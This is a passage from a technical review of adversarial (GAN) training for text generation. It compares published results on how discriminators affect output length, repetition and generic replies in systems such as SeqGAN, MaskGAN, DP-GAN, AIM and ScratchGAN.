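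The curriculum did not work on its own. Press and colleagues found that the share of generated words that also appeared in held-out news text fell from 79.9% when the generator wrote 5 characters to 59.7% at 10 and 27.0% at 32. The last figure was no better than the 28.8% the same network reached without the curriculum. Shorter strings are easier to match, but the 32-character samples were also nonsense, with long runs of question marks.

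Two additions fixed this. Each batch included every length up to the current maximum, and the generator was given a piece of real text and wrote only the last character. With the curriculum and both additions, 87.7% of the generated words were known words, and 3.8% of the four-word sequences occurred in the held-out text, compared with 0.4% for an earlier system that generated all 32 characters at once. At 64 characters, twice the longest length in training, 87.5% of the words were still known, but only 1.7% of the four-word sequences occurred in the held-out text.

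These results show that generators got worse as texts got longer. That is a reason to expect shorter text from a generator that can vary its output length, but the results don't show this happening. One printed sample, "Researchers have played people a", stops there because it reached 32 characters.

### A system that ended its own sentences

ScratchGAN comes closest to a direct test. Its generator can write an end mark at any point in a news sentence of up to 50 words, and the system fills the remaining positions with spaces. The discriminator scores the text after every word. If each word again adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the text is generated, the reward of 2D − 1 is −0.24 at the fifth word and −0.96 at the fortieth, so later words are penalized more. Padding can weaken the incentive to stop if the spaces after the end mark also earn rewards, because a generator that stops early still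 receives low rewards. A learned value for the end state changed the incentives in a similar way in the imitation experiments.

In early experiments, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that their generator produced too few short sentences and too few long ones compared with the real text. They had expected their recurrent discriminator to detect unusual lengths easily and pass that information on to the generator, but it didn't. They then added a signal for each word's position to the discriminator's input, made of eight waves with periods ranging from two words to four times the maximum length. The generated lengths then matched the real ones much better, although the generator still seemed slightly biased towards shorter sentences.

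This is thin evidence for a drift towards short text. The bias is slight and comes from one system on one collection of news sentences, and before the correction very short sentences were too rare. The researchers also didn't test whether accumulated evidence, negative rewards or something else caused the bias. But how they chose a model could have hidden stronger shortening. They saved the model every 1,000 steps and kept the version whose sentences were closest to real ones on a measure that compares numerical summaries of meaning. By their own test, this measure gets worse for sentences much shorter or longer than average, so selecting by it would tend to exclude a model that had started to cut its sentences short.

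### A discriminator that gave longer replies higher scores

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from Kannan and Vinyals's *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (2017). They took a generator trained in the same way as the one behind Smart Reply, a feature that suggested short answers to emails in Google's Inbox app, and kept it fixed. They then trained a recurrent discriminator on emails that the generator had not seen in training, half paired with the human reply and half with a reply sampled from the generator. The discriminator classified 62.5% of the replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

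To see what the discriminator had learned, Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score and by the probability the generator assigned them. The discriminator's score rose strongly with length, even when the longer replies were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals concluded that the discriminator relied too heavily on length.

The generator's and discriminator's rankings of replies of the same length were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.02. The discriminator gave low scores to the generator's most common replies, such as "Thank you!" and "Yes!". For the question "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's most probable one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the discriminator scored "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah" highest. Kannan and Vinyals point out that rarer wording isn't better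 wording, and they had no evidence that a generator that fooled the discriminator more often would please human judges more.

These results fit the earlier calculation. A discriminator would score longer replies higher if the generator's replies were shorter than people's, because a short reply would then be a sign of the machine. In the example with five- and twenty-word replies, the longer ones score higher once the generator writes short replies more than 33% of the time. A generator that starts out too brief would therefore lengthen its replies under adversarial training, and if the discriminator stayed frozen, it could keep lengthening them until they became incoherent. That is more like the padding that reward models encourage in large language models than like truncation.

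A discriminator has no built-in preference for short text. Whether it pushes a generator toward shorter or longer outputs depends on how the generator's lengths compare with human ones when training starts, on the sign of any per-word reward, and on how soon researchers retrain the discriminator. Kannan and Vinyals never updated their generator, so their experiment shows which way the discriminator would first push output length, but not what length training would have ended at.

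## Repeated words, phrases and sentences

A generator can repeat itself within a single text, as MaskGAN did in "It is a very funny film that is very funny", or use the same phrase in many texts. The discriminator's input includes any repetition within a text, although some architectures discard much of that information. Repetition across texts, such as overuse of a template, lowers the score only after the discriminator is retrained.

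### What pooling discards

SeqGAN's discriminator is a convolutional network that represents each word as a list of numbers and slides filters along the text. For 20-word texts, Yu and colleagues used 1,720 filters, each covering 1 to 20 neighbouring words. A filter outputs one value for each position in the text, and a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest, discarding where the filter responded and how many times.

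Suppose a two-word filter outputs 0.9 for "very funny" and at most 0.2 for any other pair. It outputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 on "a very funny film", and pooling keeps 0.9. It outputs 0.9 three times on "a very funny very funny very funny film", and pooling again keeps 0.9, so the rest of the network receives the same number from this filter in both cases.

Repeating a phrase creates new word pairs where the copies join. For example, "a very funny very funny film" contains the pair "funny very" and "a very funny film" does not, so a filter that responds to that pair can distinguish the two. Only filters of four words or more can distinguish two copies of "very funny" from three, because both versions contain the same pairs and triples. The four-word sequence "funny very funny very" occurs only in the version with three copies.

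Detecting repeated words that are further apart requires wider filters. Chen and colleagues printed a caption from RelGAN, a language GAN that uses a smooth approximation to the random draw: "a white toilet sits on the side of a toilet in a bathroom". A filter would have to span eight words to cover both toilets. SeqGAN has filters that wide, and its 20-word filters cover the whole text, so pooling discards none of their output. However, a filter adds up a separate contribution from each position and doesn't compare positions. It can therefore count one particular word, but it has no simple way to detect that a word occurs twice regardless of which word it is.

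Pooling makes repetition harder to detect but doesn't hide it completely. Yu and colleagues didn't test how much this matters. Fedus and colleagues tried convolutional discriminators for MaskGAN but got their best results with recurrent ones, which read the words in order and don't need pooling. They compared overall performance rather than repetition. MaskGAN also produced repetitive film reviews with a recurrent discriminator, so pooling can't be the only cause of repetition.

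### Filling in blanks

MaskGAN learns by filling gaps in human text. The researchers delete some words, often half, and the generator reads the remaining text with the gaps marked. It then fills the gaps from left to right, using the human words on both sides and the words it has already supplied. For each word in the completed text, the discriminator estimates the probability that it is the original. The generator's reward for a word is the log of that probability, plus discounted rewards for the words after it.

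Fedus and colleagues expected that filling gaps in text would reduce mode collapse, since the surrounding words limit what the generator can write. The task is also harder for the discriminator, which lowers the risk that it becomes nearly perfect and rejects everything. Removing several consecutive words gave better samples than removing scattered ones. The researchers suggested that longer gaps train the generator more in continuing its own text.

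Scoring individual words creates a problem with repetition that scoring whole sentences doesn't. Suppose the completed text reads "the director director guided the series". One copy of "director" must be wrong, but the original could have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". When the discriminator received only the completed text, it gave both copies the same probability of being real, so the generator's penalty for the repetition was too small.

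If a word is mistakenly repeated, exactly one of the two copies is the generator's, and nothing indicates which, the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that each copy is human-written is 0.5. The generator's reward is then log 0.5, or −0.69. When half of the words in a text are the generator's, a perfectly human-like word also scores about 0.5, so the generator gets about the same reward for an obvious repetition as for a flawless word.

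Fedus and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by also giving the discriminator the text with its gaps. The discriminator can then tell, for example, that the first "director" is human and the second fills a gap, and it can give the second a very low score. A score of 0.01 would give a reward of −4.6. SeqGAN avoids the ambiguity by using rollouts. Rollouts from "the director" can still end in good sentences, while every rollout from "the director director" contains the mistake, so the estimated reward falls at the second copy.

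### Repetition in MaskGAN's film reviews

The repetition returned under bad training settings. The "very funny" review continues with "It s a very funny movie and it s charming". Fedus and colleagues note that this is milder than the collapse to a single repeated letter that others had reported, because the phrases are grammatical. They add that the discriminator might recognise such text as abnormal.

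Another failure came from a measure the researchers used to monitor training, the number of distinct short word sequences in the generator's output that also occur in held-out human text. One model improved greatly on the four-word version of this measure while becoming much worse at predicting human text. Three of its reviews begin "It is a great movie", "It s a great film" and "It s not the best movie", and two of them continue with "It s just a". A person reading only one of these reviews would have little reason to object to its opening.

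Other failures had little to do with repetition. Some completions didn't fit the words after the gap, as in "Cartoon is one of those films me when I first saw it". Others contradicted themselves, calling a film terrible and then great.

Fedus and colleagues had each system write whole texts from scratch and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share was 88.2% for MaskGAN, 92.6% for MaskMLE (the same network after likelihood training on the gap-filling task), and 91.9% for the language model from which both started. The repeated share was therefore about 1.6 times as high for MaskGAN (11.8%) as for MaskMLE (7.4%). No system wrote the same complete text twice.

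The paper's text describes the samples as 10,000 film reviews of 40 words each, but the table's caption describes them as 1,000 news extracts of 20 words each. The systems rank the same either way, but the percentages depend on the size of the collection, since a larger one contains more repeats. The count also combines repetition within texts and repetition across them, so it doesn't show which kind increased.

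MaskGAN's samples had a perplexity of 108.3 under the original language model, compared with 273.1 for MaskMLE's. A perplexity of 108 means that each word is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random choice among 108 equally likely words. Low perplexity can be a sign of repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. But the same model had a perplexity of 105.6 on held-out human reviews, so MaskGAN's samples were about as predictable as human writing. MaskMLE's samples were much less predictable, which Fedus and colleagues attributed to errors that accumulated along the text.

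Raters also preferred MaskGAN. They compared two extracts at a time and could choose either or neither. The table gives the share of 300 ratings that favoured each side on overall quality.

| Comparison | Film reviews, 40 words | News, 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| MaskGAN / MaskMLE | 44.3% / 18.3% | 35.0% / 26.3% |
| MaskGAN / original language model | 58.0% / 15.7% | 35.3% / 27.3% |
| MaskGAN / SeqGAN | – | 37.0% / 32.0% |
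| MaskGAN / human text | 16.7% / 62.3% | – |

Raters' preference for MaskGAN over MaskMLE is clear for film reviews and much smaller for news. This is compatible with the evidence of repetition, because raters who see two extracts from different sources can't tell that one source keeps using the same phrases. The generator's perplexity on human text rose steadily during adversarial training and reached 400 in the final model. MaskGAN wrote better individual texts than MaskMLE but assigned a very low probability to much of what people write.

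### The same phrases in many texts

Self-BLEU measures repetition across a generator's outputs by calculating how closely the wording of each output overlaps with the others, so a higher score means less variety. In the Texygen benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, five language GANs all scored higher than a generator trained only with likelihood, at every sequence length tested. For sequences of up to four words, the likelihood-trained generator scored 0.583, SeqGAN 0.670 and LeakGAN 0.848.

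The Self-BLEU scores are the most direct evidence that adversarial training increased repetition across samples, but a generator that makes random mistakes also scores low, because its mistakes differ from one text to the next. A second measure is how improbable human sentences are under the generator, which penalises a generator that leaves out some of what people write. In the results collected by Chen and colleagues, SeqGAN did worse than likelihood training on this measure too, with 1.082 against 0.718 on image captions and 2.773 against 2.382 on news. LeakGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on both datasets, with 0.679 and 2.356, so the evidence against it depends on the measure.

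In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) tested whether a discriminator can learn to detect this kind of repetition. They used 12 systems that wrote product reviews, four of them from the language GAN literature. They trained seven discriminators on a mix of human reviews and reviews from all the systems, most of which supplied 22,750 training reviews each. They recruited 900 people, each of whom labelled 20 reviews as real or fake.

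The systems with the least varied output fooled people most often, but the discriminators caught them easily. A stock phrase that occurs in hundreds of a system's reviews looks normal to someone who reads one of them, but it is a reliable clue for a classifier trained on thousands. Human ratings of single texts are therefore a poor test for repetition across samples. The result also matches the calculation for refitted discriminators, in which a template's score falls as the generator overuses it.

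Some of the other systems in this experiment produced less varied text than the GANs. The GANs' reviews were generally the hardest for the discriminators to detect, but people spotted them easily. An ordinary recurrent network that sampled from its unmodified probabilities did about as well against the discriminators. Variety therefore depends on how a system chooses words as well as on how it was trained, so a comparison between a GAN and a likelihood-trained generator can go either way if their sampling settings differ.

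### When every output scores near zero

Even a discriminator that detects repetition may not give the generator a useful reward. In *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier like SeqGAN's on restaurant reviews from Yelp and food reviews from Amazon. After 10 passes over the data, it separated human from generated text with 98.35% accuracy on Yelp and 99.63% on Amazon, so nearly all generated text scored close to zero. "Love it!" and the more informative "Both had the brisket and it was delicious" received practically the same reward, which did little to steer the generator toward the second.

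Scores also saturate at the top of the scale. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a fairly novel sentence scores 0.997 and an extremely novel one scores 0.998. Part of the problem comes from using D itself as the reward. The log ratio from the earlier table, log(D/(1−D)), would give these sentences 5.8 and 6.2, and would also spread out scores near zero. Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

They instead replaced the classifier with a language model. Where the classifier outputs one probability that a text is human, this discriminator outputs a probability $M$ for each word given the words before it, and the reward for the word is

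$$R(y_k)=-\log M(y_k\mid y_1\ldots y_{k-1}).$$

Training the discriminator lowers the average reward of generated text and raises that of human text, so it learns to assign high probability to the generator's usual wording and low probability to human wording. If the generator keeps writing "love it", the probability of "it" after "love" might reach 0.8, which gives a reward of 0.22. A word with a probability of 0.001 would get a reward of 6.9. The reward has no upper limit, so it doesn't flatten out for novel text. The full system, DP-GAN, multiplies each word's reward by the average reward of its sentence.

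The table compares DP-GAN with SeqGAN and a likelihood-trained generator on Yelp reviews and film-subtitle dialogue. The rates per 1,000 words come from dividing the published counts.

| Task and system | Words written | Distinct three-word sequences | Per 1,000 words | Distinct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, likelihood | 151,200 | 6,600 | 44 | 3,900 |
| Yelp, SeqGAN | 140,500 | 6,100 | 43 | 3,600 |
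| Yelp, DP-GAN | 406,800 | 49,600 | 122 | 17,300 |
| Dialogue, likelihood | 81,100 | 6,300 | 78 | 4,100 |
| Dialogue, SeqGAN | 83,400 | 6,500 | 78 | 4,500 |
| Dialogue, DP-GAN | 97,300 | 19,100 | 196 | 8,000 |

SeqGAN was about as repetitive as the likelihood-trained generator on both tasks, so in this experiment the classifier's reward neither caused nor removed the repetition. DP-GAN wrote far more varied text, even after allowing for length. Three annotators ranked the systems' outputs on 200 test items, and on Yelp DP-GAN had the best average rank for diversity, 1.23, compared with 1.73 for likelihood training and 2.40 for SeqGAN. DP-GAN also ranked best overall on all three tasks, though SeqGAN was more fluent on each.

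DP-GAN's outputs on Yelp were almost three times as long as the other systems'. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the sentence-level reward, which is low for short, repeated text. The reward for every word is also positive, and as in the imitation-learning experiments, summing positive rewards encourages a generator to keep writing. The evidence for this second explanation is mixed, because a version with only word-level rewards wrote longer reviews than the likelihood-trained generator but slightly shorter dialogue.

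The language-model discriminator's training objective has no optimum, because the discriminator can always improve by giving a human sentence an even lower probability. There is therefore no equivalent of the formula $D^*=p/(p+q)$, or of the proof that the generator ends up matching human writing. An unbounded reward for surprise could also favour nonsense. DP-GAN counters this by alternating its policy gradient updates with updates on human text, and the annotators found only a small loss of fluency.

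### Repetition without a discriminator

Language models that have never trained against a discriminator can repeat themselves much more than any of these systems. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 762-million-parameter language model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The share of repetitive passages depended almost entirely on how the system picked each word from the model's probabilities.

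| Method of choosing words | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable word (greedy) | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 words, sharpened | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling from the most probable words that cover 95% | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

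Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Like the greedy method, it looks for highly probable text, and the most probable text is often a loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones, became more probable with each repetition. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, the most probable continuation is usually to repeat it. Human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row.

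Sampling reduces these loops, but *Straight to the Gradient* (2021), a later study of repetition, endorses the view that sampling does not correct the fault in the trained model. One remedy that needs no discriminator is unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted words, such as those that have already occurred. The penalty for a word with probability P is −log(1−P), which rises from about 0.1 at P = 0.1 to 2.3 at P = 0.9.

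SeqGAN and MaskGAN sample their words during training, so they should be compared with the sampling rows of the table, where loops are nearly as rare as in human text. But training can make a generator resemble the greedy row even if the sampling method stays the same. In the policy gradient experiments on translation, training sharpened the output distribution even when every word earned the same reward. GPT-2's loop rate was 8.86% with a sharpened distribution over the top 40 words and only 0.78% with the same 40 words unsharpened. Adversarial training could therefore produce repetition through sharpening alone, even if the discriminator scored repeated phrases no higher than other text. A generator trained with a constant reward would separate the effect of sharpening from that of the discriminator's scores, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Fedus and colleagues included one.

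## Generic sentences that fit anywhere

A stock sentence such as "I don't know" is complete, repeats nothing, and is something people write themselves. It deserves a low score only if the generator uses it too often or it doesn't suit the prompt, and discriminators have trouble learning to detect either problem.

### Templates among human text

In the first section's example, "I don't know" makes up 2 of every 1,000 human replies and 6 of every 1,000 generated ones, and the optimal discriminator scores it 0.25. A much lower score would raise the discriminator's training loss, because it would apply to the human copies too. The eight copies add 4.5 to the loss at a score of 0.25 and 9.3 at a score of 0.01. One generator in the experiments of Li and colleagues wrote the garbled reply "objects pick objects up objects". People don't write this, so a discriminator can score it near zero without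 raising its loss on human replies.

Learning the right score for a template also reduces the discriminator's loss very little. If it scores all 2,000 replies at 0.5, its loss is 1,386, and lowering the score of "I don't know" to 0.25 reduces this by 1.0. If a fifth of the generated replies contain some error that people never make, learning to detect that error reduces the loss by about 150. A network with limited capacity and few updates will probably learn to detect the error long before it scores the template correctly. It can still learn to give stock replies lower scores eventually, as the discriminator trained on emails did with "Thank you!".

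### A reply for every prompt

In dialogue, the discriminator should score a reply together with its prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are questions and half are statements, and people reply "I don't know" to 3.8% of the questions and 0.2% of the statements. The generator gives this reply to 2% of both. Overall, the reply appears in 2% of human dialogues and 2% of generated ones, so a discriminator that ignores the prompt scores it 0.5 every time. A discriminator that uses the prompt scores it 0.66 after a question and 0.09 after a statement.

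A discriminator that detects only the rough topic of a prompt may favour templates even more. It might catch a reply about socks to a question about phones, but miss that "I don't know" is an odd response to a statement. A generator that produces specific replies then risks a penalty whenever it gets the topic wrong, while a template has no topic to get wrong. Templates had the same advantage in the earlier worked example, where attempts at specific replies often came out broken.

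Tests by Li and colleagues show how weak this attention can be. They trained classifiers to tell human dialogues from machine ones, so that they could evaluate their systems automatically, and checked the classifiers on four cases with known answers. In two cases, both sets of dialogues came from the same source, so the right error rate was 50%. In the other two, the classifier had to separate real dialogues from ones whose reply was a random line or the line after the true reply, so the right error rate was zero. The classifier they went on to use, which had a similar structure to their training discriminator, deviated from the right error rate by 0.193 on average, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. If the whole deviation came from the mismatched replies, the classifier got about 39% of those dialogues wrong.

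A simpler classifier that only counted words scored 0.232, barely better than guessing. This makes sense because a random human line contains the same kinds of words as a true reply, so word counts don't show whether the reply fits. The best classifier scored 0.152 and also used estimates of how probable the reply was given the prompt, and how probable the prompt was given the reply.

### Generic replies before adversarial training

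Dialogue systems gave generic replies before anyone trained them against discriminators. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports that systems trained on likelihood gave safe, commonplace replies whatever the input, and attributes this to the training objective. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) repeats their explanation that such replies get high probability because they suit many contexts, and also mentions scarce data as a possible cause.

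Generic replies can also result from how the system chooses its words. Suppose that people answer a prompt with "I don't know" 5% of the time and otherwise spread their answers evenly over 200 specific replies. Each specific reply has a probability of less than 0.5%. A generator that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always gives the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time, although 95% of human replies are specific.

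The 2015 paper proposed choosing replies by mutual information, which measures how much the reply reveals about the prompt. If there are 1,000 equally likely prompts and "I don't know" is an equally common answer to all of them, a reader who sees that reply still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the prompt. If a specific reply fits only ten of the prompts, the chance is 1 in 10. In practice, a system can generate many candidate replies and rank them partly by how well a second model, trained in the reverse direction, predicts the prompt from each one.

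### Adversarial training on film subtitles

Li and colleagues used this mutual-information method as their main baseline when they introduced adversarial training for dialogue. Their generator read two lines of film dialogue and wrote the next one. The discriminator encoded each line separately, combined the encodings with a second recurrent network, and estimated the probability that a person had written the reply. They updated the discriminator five times for every generator update. In its initial training, half of the machine replies came from mutual-information ranking and half from random sampling, so the examples included both bland and garbled text.

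The researchers trained a new classifier to distinguish each finished system's replies from human ones and reported its error rate, which would be 50% if the system imitated human dialogue perfectly. As a check, they measured how accurately a classifier could separate the system's replies from random human lines.

| System | Fools the classifier | Separable from random human lines |
|---|---|---|
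| Likelihood, beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Likelihood, most probable word | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Mutual information, reverse model | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Mutual information, penalty on common replies | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| Likelihood, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, reward for each word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Random sampling fooled the classifier far more often than anything else, but its replies were sometimes incoherent or off topic, which the second column reflects. The second column does not penalise bland replies, because a system that always answers "I don't know" is very easy to separate from random human lines. The evidence that adversarial training made replies less generic therefore comes from the first column, where the better adversarial system beat the reverse-model ranking by 2.5 percentage points. The classifier still recognised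 nine in ten of that system's replies as machine-written.

Human judges saw a much larger difference. Three judges compared the replies of the adversarial system and the mutual-information system for each of 200 items. They preferred the adversarial reply in 62% of cases and the mutual-information reply in 18%, with 20% ties. For simulated conversations of three turns, they preferred the adversarial system in 72% of cases and the mutual-information system in 10%, with 18% ties. The judges decided which output was better overall, so these results don't show how much of the preference came from less generic replies.

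When the researchers tried the same training on machine translation, they found no clear improvement. They suggested that adversarial training helps most where many different outputs are acceptable, as in conversation.

### Rules added by hand

Besides using a discriminator, Li and colleagues added four rules to prevent poor replies. They removed training examples whose replies were shorter than five words. They gave replies with distinctive words a higher learning rate, up to a limit tied to the least distinctive reply in the batch, so that generic replies influenced the generator less. During beam search, they penalised candidates that branched from the same partial reply, to keep the candidates varied. They also penalised content words that the reply had already used. Li and colleagues reported that the length filter significantly improved the general quality of replies, and that the penalty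 on reused words "dramatically decreases" repetition such as "no. no. no. no. no."

These rules can't by themselves explain the adversarial system's advantage over the likelihood baselines, because the researchers applied them to those baselines too. But they never ran the adversarial system without the rules, so it is unclear whether the discriminator would have suppressed short, dull and repeated replies on its own, or whether the system's advantage depended on rules that had already removed the worst ones.

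The rules and the discriminator together still left many templates. In the printed samples, the adversarial system with a reward for each word answers "i don't think so" to both a remark about a pet snake and a question about DNA. The version with one reward per reply answers "i don't know what to do" to three unrelated lines, including a question about how the speakers paid for their suits. The likelihood baseline has its own templates, and even with the rules it sometimes repeats itself, as in "sammy wrote the test sammy wrote the test".

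Training without a discriminator can also reduce generic replies. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) gives rare words more weight in the likelihood loss, much like the learning-rate rule. It reports top results for variety with no loss of quality, and training as stable as ordinary likelihood training. In *Dialogue Generation*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) kept the adversarial approach but replaced the reward. They argued that a poor discriminator gives sparse and unstable rewards, which can trap the generator in a local optimum or lead it to produce nonsense.

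### Rewarding replies that reveal the prompt

In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) separated two problems that earlier work had treated as one. A system can vary its wording and still say nothing informative, as in "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". Or it can say something informative but always the same thing, such as "I like music" and never "I like jazz". They trained against a discriminator to encourage variety and added a mutual-information reward to encourage informative replies.

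Their method, AIM, trains a reverse model $q$ to predict the prompt $S$ from the generated reply $T$. The mutual information between prompts and replies satisfies

$$I(S;T)\;\geq\;H(S)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(S\mid T)\big],$$

where $H(S)$, the entropy of the prompts, doesn't depend on the generator. Raising the average of log q(S|T) therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a perfect reverse model gives a reward of −6.9 for "I don't know" and −2.3 for a reply that fits ten prompts. Ranking by mutual information only picks among replies that the generator already produces. Training on it changes which replies the generator produces.

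AIM's discriminator also makes the prompt harder for the generator to ignore. One network turns the prompt into a vector, another does the same for the reply, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. But a generic reply could still score fairly well if its vector is close to those of many prompts.

Zhang and colleagues compared several systems on 2 million Reddit exchanges and 7 million Twitter conversations. The entropy figures in the table measure how evenly a system spreads its output over different four-word sequences, so a higher figure means more varied output.

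| System | Distinct word pairs, Reddit | Entropy, Reddit | Entropy, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 15.3% | 6.807 | 6.427 |
| Mutual-information ranking | 12.7% | 7.142 | 7.156 |
| Discriminator only | 19.9% | 7.864 | 6.631 |
| AIM | 20.5% | 8.014 | 7.245 |
| AIM, trained in both directions | 22.0% | 8.128 | 7.907 |
| Human replies | 61.6% | 9.566 | – |

On Reddit, the discriminator alone produced about 80% of the full system's gain over likelihood training in entropy, a measure of how varied the replies are. On Twitter it produced only 14%, and replies became slightly less similar to the human ones, though the mutual-information reward more than made up for that loss. Every system's replies remained far less varied than people's.

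Human judges saw little difference between the systems. Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 prompts and found the full system more informative than the likelihood system 53.2% of the time and than mutual-information ranking 51.6% of the time. The system with only a discriminator did no better than the ranking method, at 49.5%. Against human replies, the full system won 38.5% of comparisons. The margins between systems are much smaller than the 62% to 18% that Li and colleagues reported, although the two experiments used different systems and questions.

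### Quality and variety in Texygen

Both dialogue experiments included likelihood baselines that pick highly probable replies, so these baselines are especially prone to stock replies. The Texygen benchmark by Zhu and colleagues tested language GANs on generating text without prompts. Each system learned from 10,000 image captions, first by likelihood training and then by 100 rounds of adversarial training. The table gives BLEU against held-out human captions (higher is better) and Self-BLEU (lower means more variety), both for sequences of up to four words.

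| System | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.305 | 0.583 |
| SeqGAN | 0.294 | 0.670 |
| MaliGAN | 0.257 | 0.606 |
| RankGAN | 0.264 | 0.762 |
| TextGAN | 0.277 | 0.804 |
| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.848 |

MaliGAN rescales the discriminator's rewards within each batch, RankGAN ranks sentences instead of classifying them, and TextGAN trains the generator to match features of real text. These three and SeqGAN did worse than likelihood training on both measures, so they lost variety without any gain here. Only LeakGAN wrote captions closer to human ones than likelihood training did, but it also had the least variety. A separate measure of similarity to the training data peaked during likelihood training for every GAN, and only LeakGAN maintained its score once adversarial training began.

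LeakGAN's result could be a real improvement or just a different balance between quality and variety. Any generator can produce safer text by avoiding its less probable words. To judge LeakGAN, researchers need to know how well a likelihood-trained generator would do if its variety were reduced by the same amount.

### Temperature sweeps

Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2020), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, addressed this by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before they become probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly. The adjustment happens when the system writes, so it needs no further training.

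A generator can produce a single generic sentence without any adversarial training. One likelihood-trained model of news text produced word salad at a temperature of 2, grammatical sentences that often lacked overall coherence at 1, and mostly good samples at 0.7. At 0 it wrote the same sentence every time, reporting that a company's shares had risen to their highest "since the end of the year".

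Caccia and colleagues sampled from each system at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which gave a curve for each system instead of a single point. A system with higher quality at every level of variety is better whichever balance a user prefers.

They built their own GAN from SeqGAN and improvements proposed in later papers. For each dataset, they tried 300 configurations of it and only a sixth as many of the likelihood-trained model. They measured variety with Self-BLEU and by training a new language model on each system's output and testing it on real text. The new model does badly if the output leaves out much of what people write. They measured quality with BLEU and with the score that a language model trained on real text gave the samples.

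The likelihood-trained model beat the GANs across the whole range of quality and variety, on synthetic text and on news. On news, lowering its temperature to 0.8 gave a BLEU of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU of 0.41 for sequences of up to five words. LeakGAN was worse on both, with 0.27 and 0.51. Cooperative training, a non-adversarial alternative, matched likelihood training on synthetic text but did worse on news.

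The synthetic task shows that measuring quality alone can be misleading. Researchers score each system by how improbable its outputs are under the random network that generates the training data, and lower scores are better. A system could therefore get the best score by repeating a single sequence. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and LeakGAN 7.04, while the likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 4.58 at a temperature near zero.

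Caccia and colleagues found that the GAN's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and that held-out text became less probable under the model. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, but without the noisy gradients and unstable training that come with a discriminator, which may be why it beats adversarial training. The best GAN configurations had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood training, which suggests that larger adversarial updates did more harm than good. The researchers left open whether adversarial training taught the generator anything new or only sharpened its output. The second explanation is plausible, because a constant reward also sharpened the output in the translation experiments.

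The comparison has some weaknesses. BLEU is a crude measure of quality. Samples that matched the BLEU of real news still lacked coherence, and consistently good samples had about twice that BLEU. Temperature also changes each word's probabilities separately, which makes the beginnings of sentences especially uniform. The likelihood-trained model did slightly better with two other ways of trading variety for quality than it did with temperature, and it still beat the GAN under both.

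These results don't settle the question for dialogue, because the texts were generated without prompts. Li and colleagues tested their likelihood model by choosing the most probable words and by full random sampling, but reported nothing in between. A moderate temperature might have given replies that were less generic than the most probable ones and more coherent than the random ones. They didn't report that comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the adversarial system's advantage the likelihood model could have matched with a different sampling setting.

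### ScratchGAN's answer

If the best language GANs stay close to their likelihood-trained starting point, the sweeps may be weak evidence of what adversarial training can do. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues gave this as a reason to train ScratchGAN without a likelihood stage. The system needed a reward for every word, large batches and a regularised discriminator. Training was stable, with no mode collapse in 50 runs from different random starting points.

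"Training Language GANs from Scratch" used the temperature sweep and got mixed results. ScratchGAN did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on Fréchet Embedding Distance, which compares sentence meanings and reflects both quality and variety. But the language-model measures that Caccia and colleagues used suggested that the likelihood-trained model's samples were more varied. Human news text had a perplexity of 154 under ScratchGAN and 42 under the likelihood-trained model, so ScratchGAN gave it much lower probability.

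Each measure favours one kind of model. Likelihood training directly minimises perplexity, and the language models used as judges were also trained by likelihood. ScratchGAN won only on Fréchet distance, where it had an advantage because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used that measure to choose its final version. They chose the likelihood-trained model's final version by perplexity. They summarise the result as ScratchGAN giving up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

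ScratchGAN seems to depend less on stock phrases. Its samples shared sequences of five or more words with the training text less often than samples from the likelihood-trained model or even unseen human sentences did. But a low rate of shared phrases can come from errors as well as originality, and many of the printed samples are ungrammatical, such as one that begins "Keith is also held in 2005".

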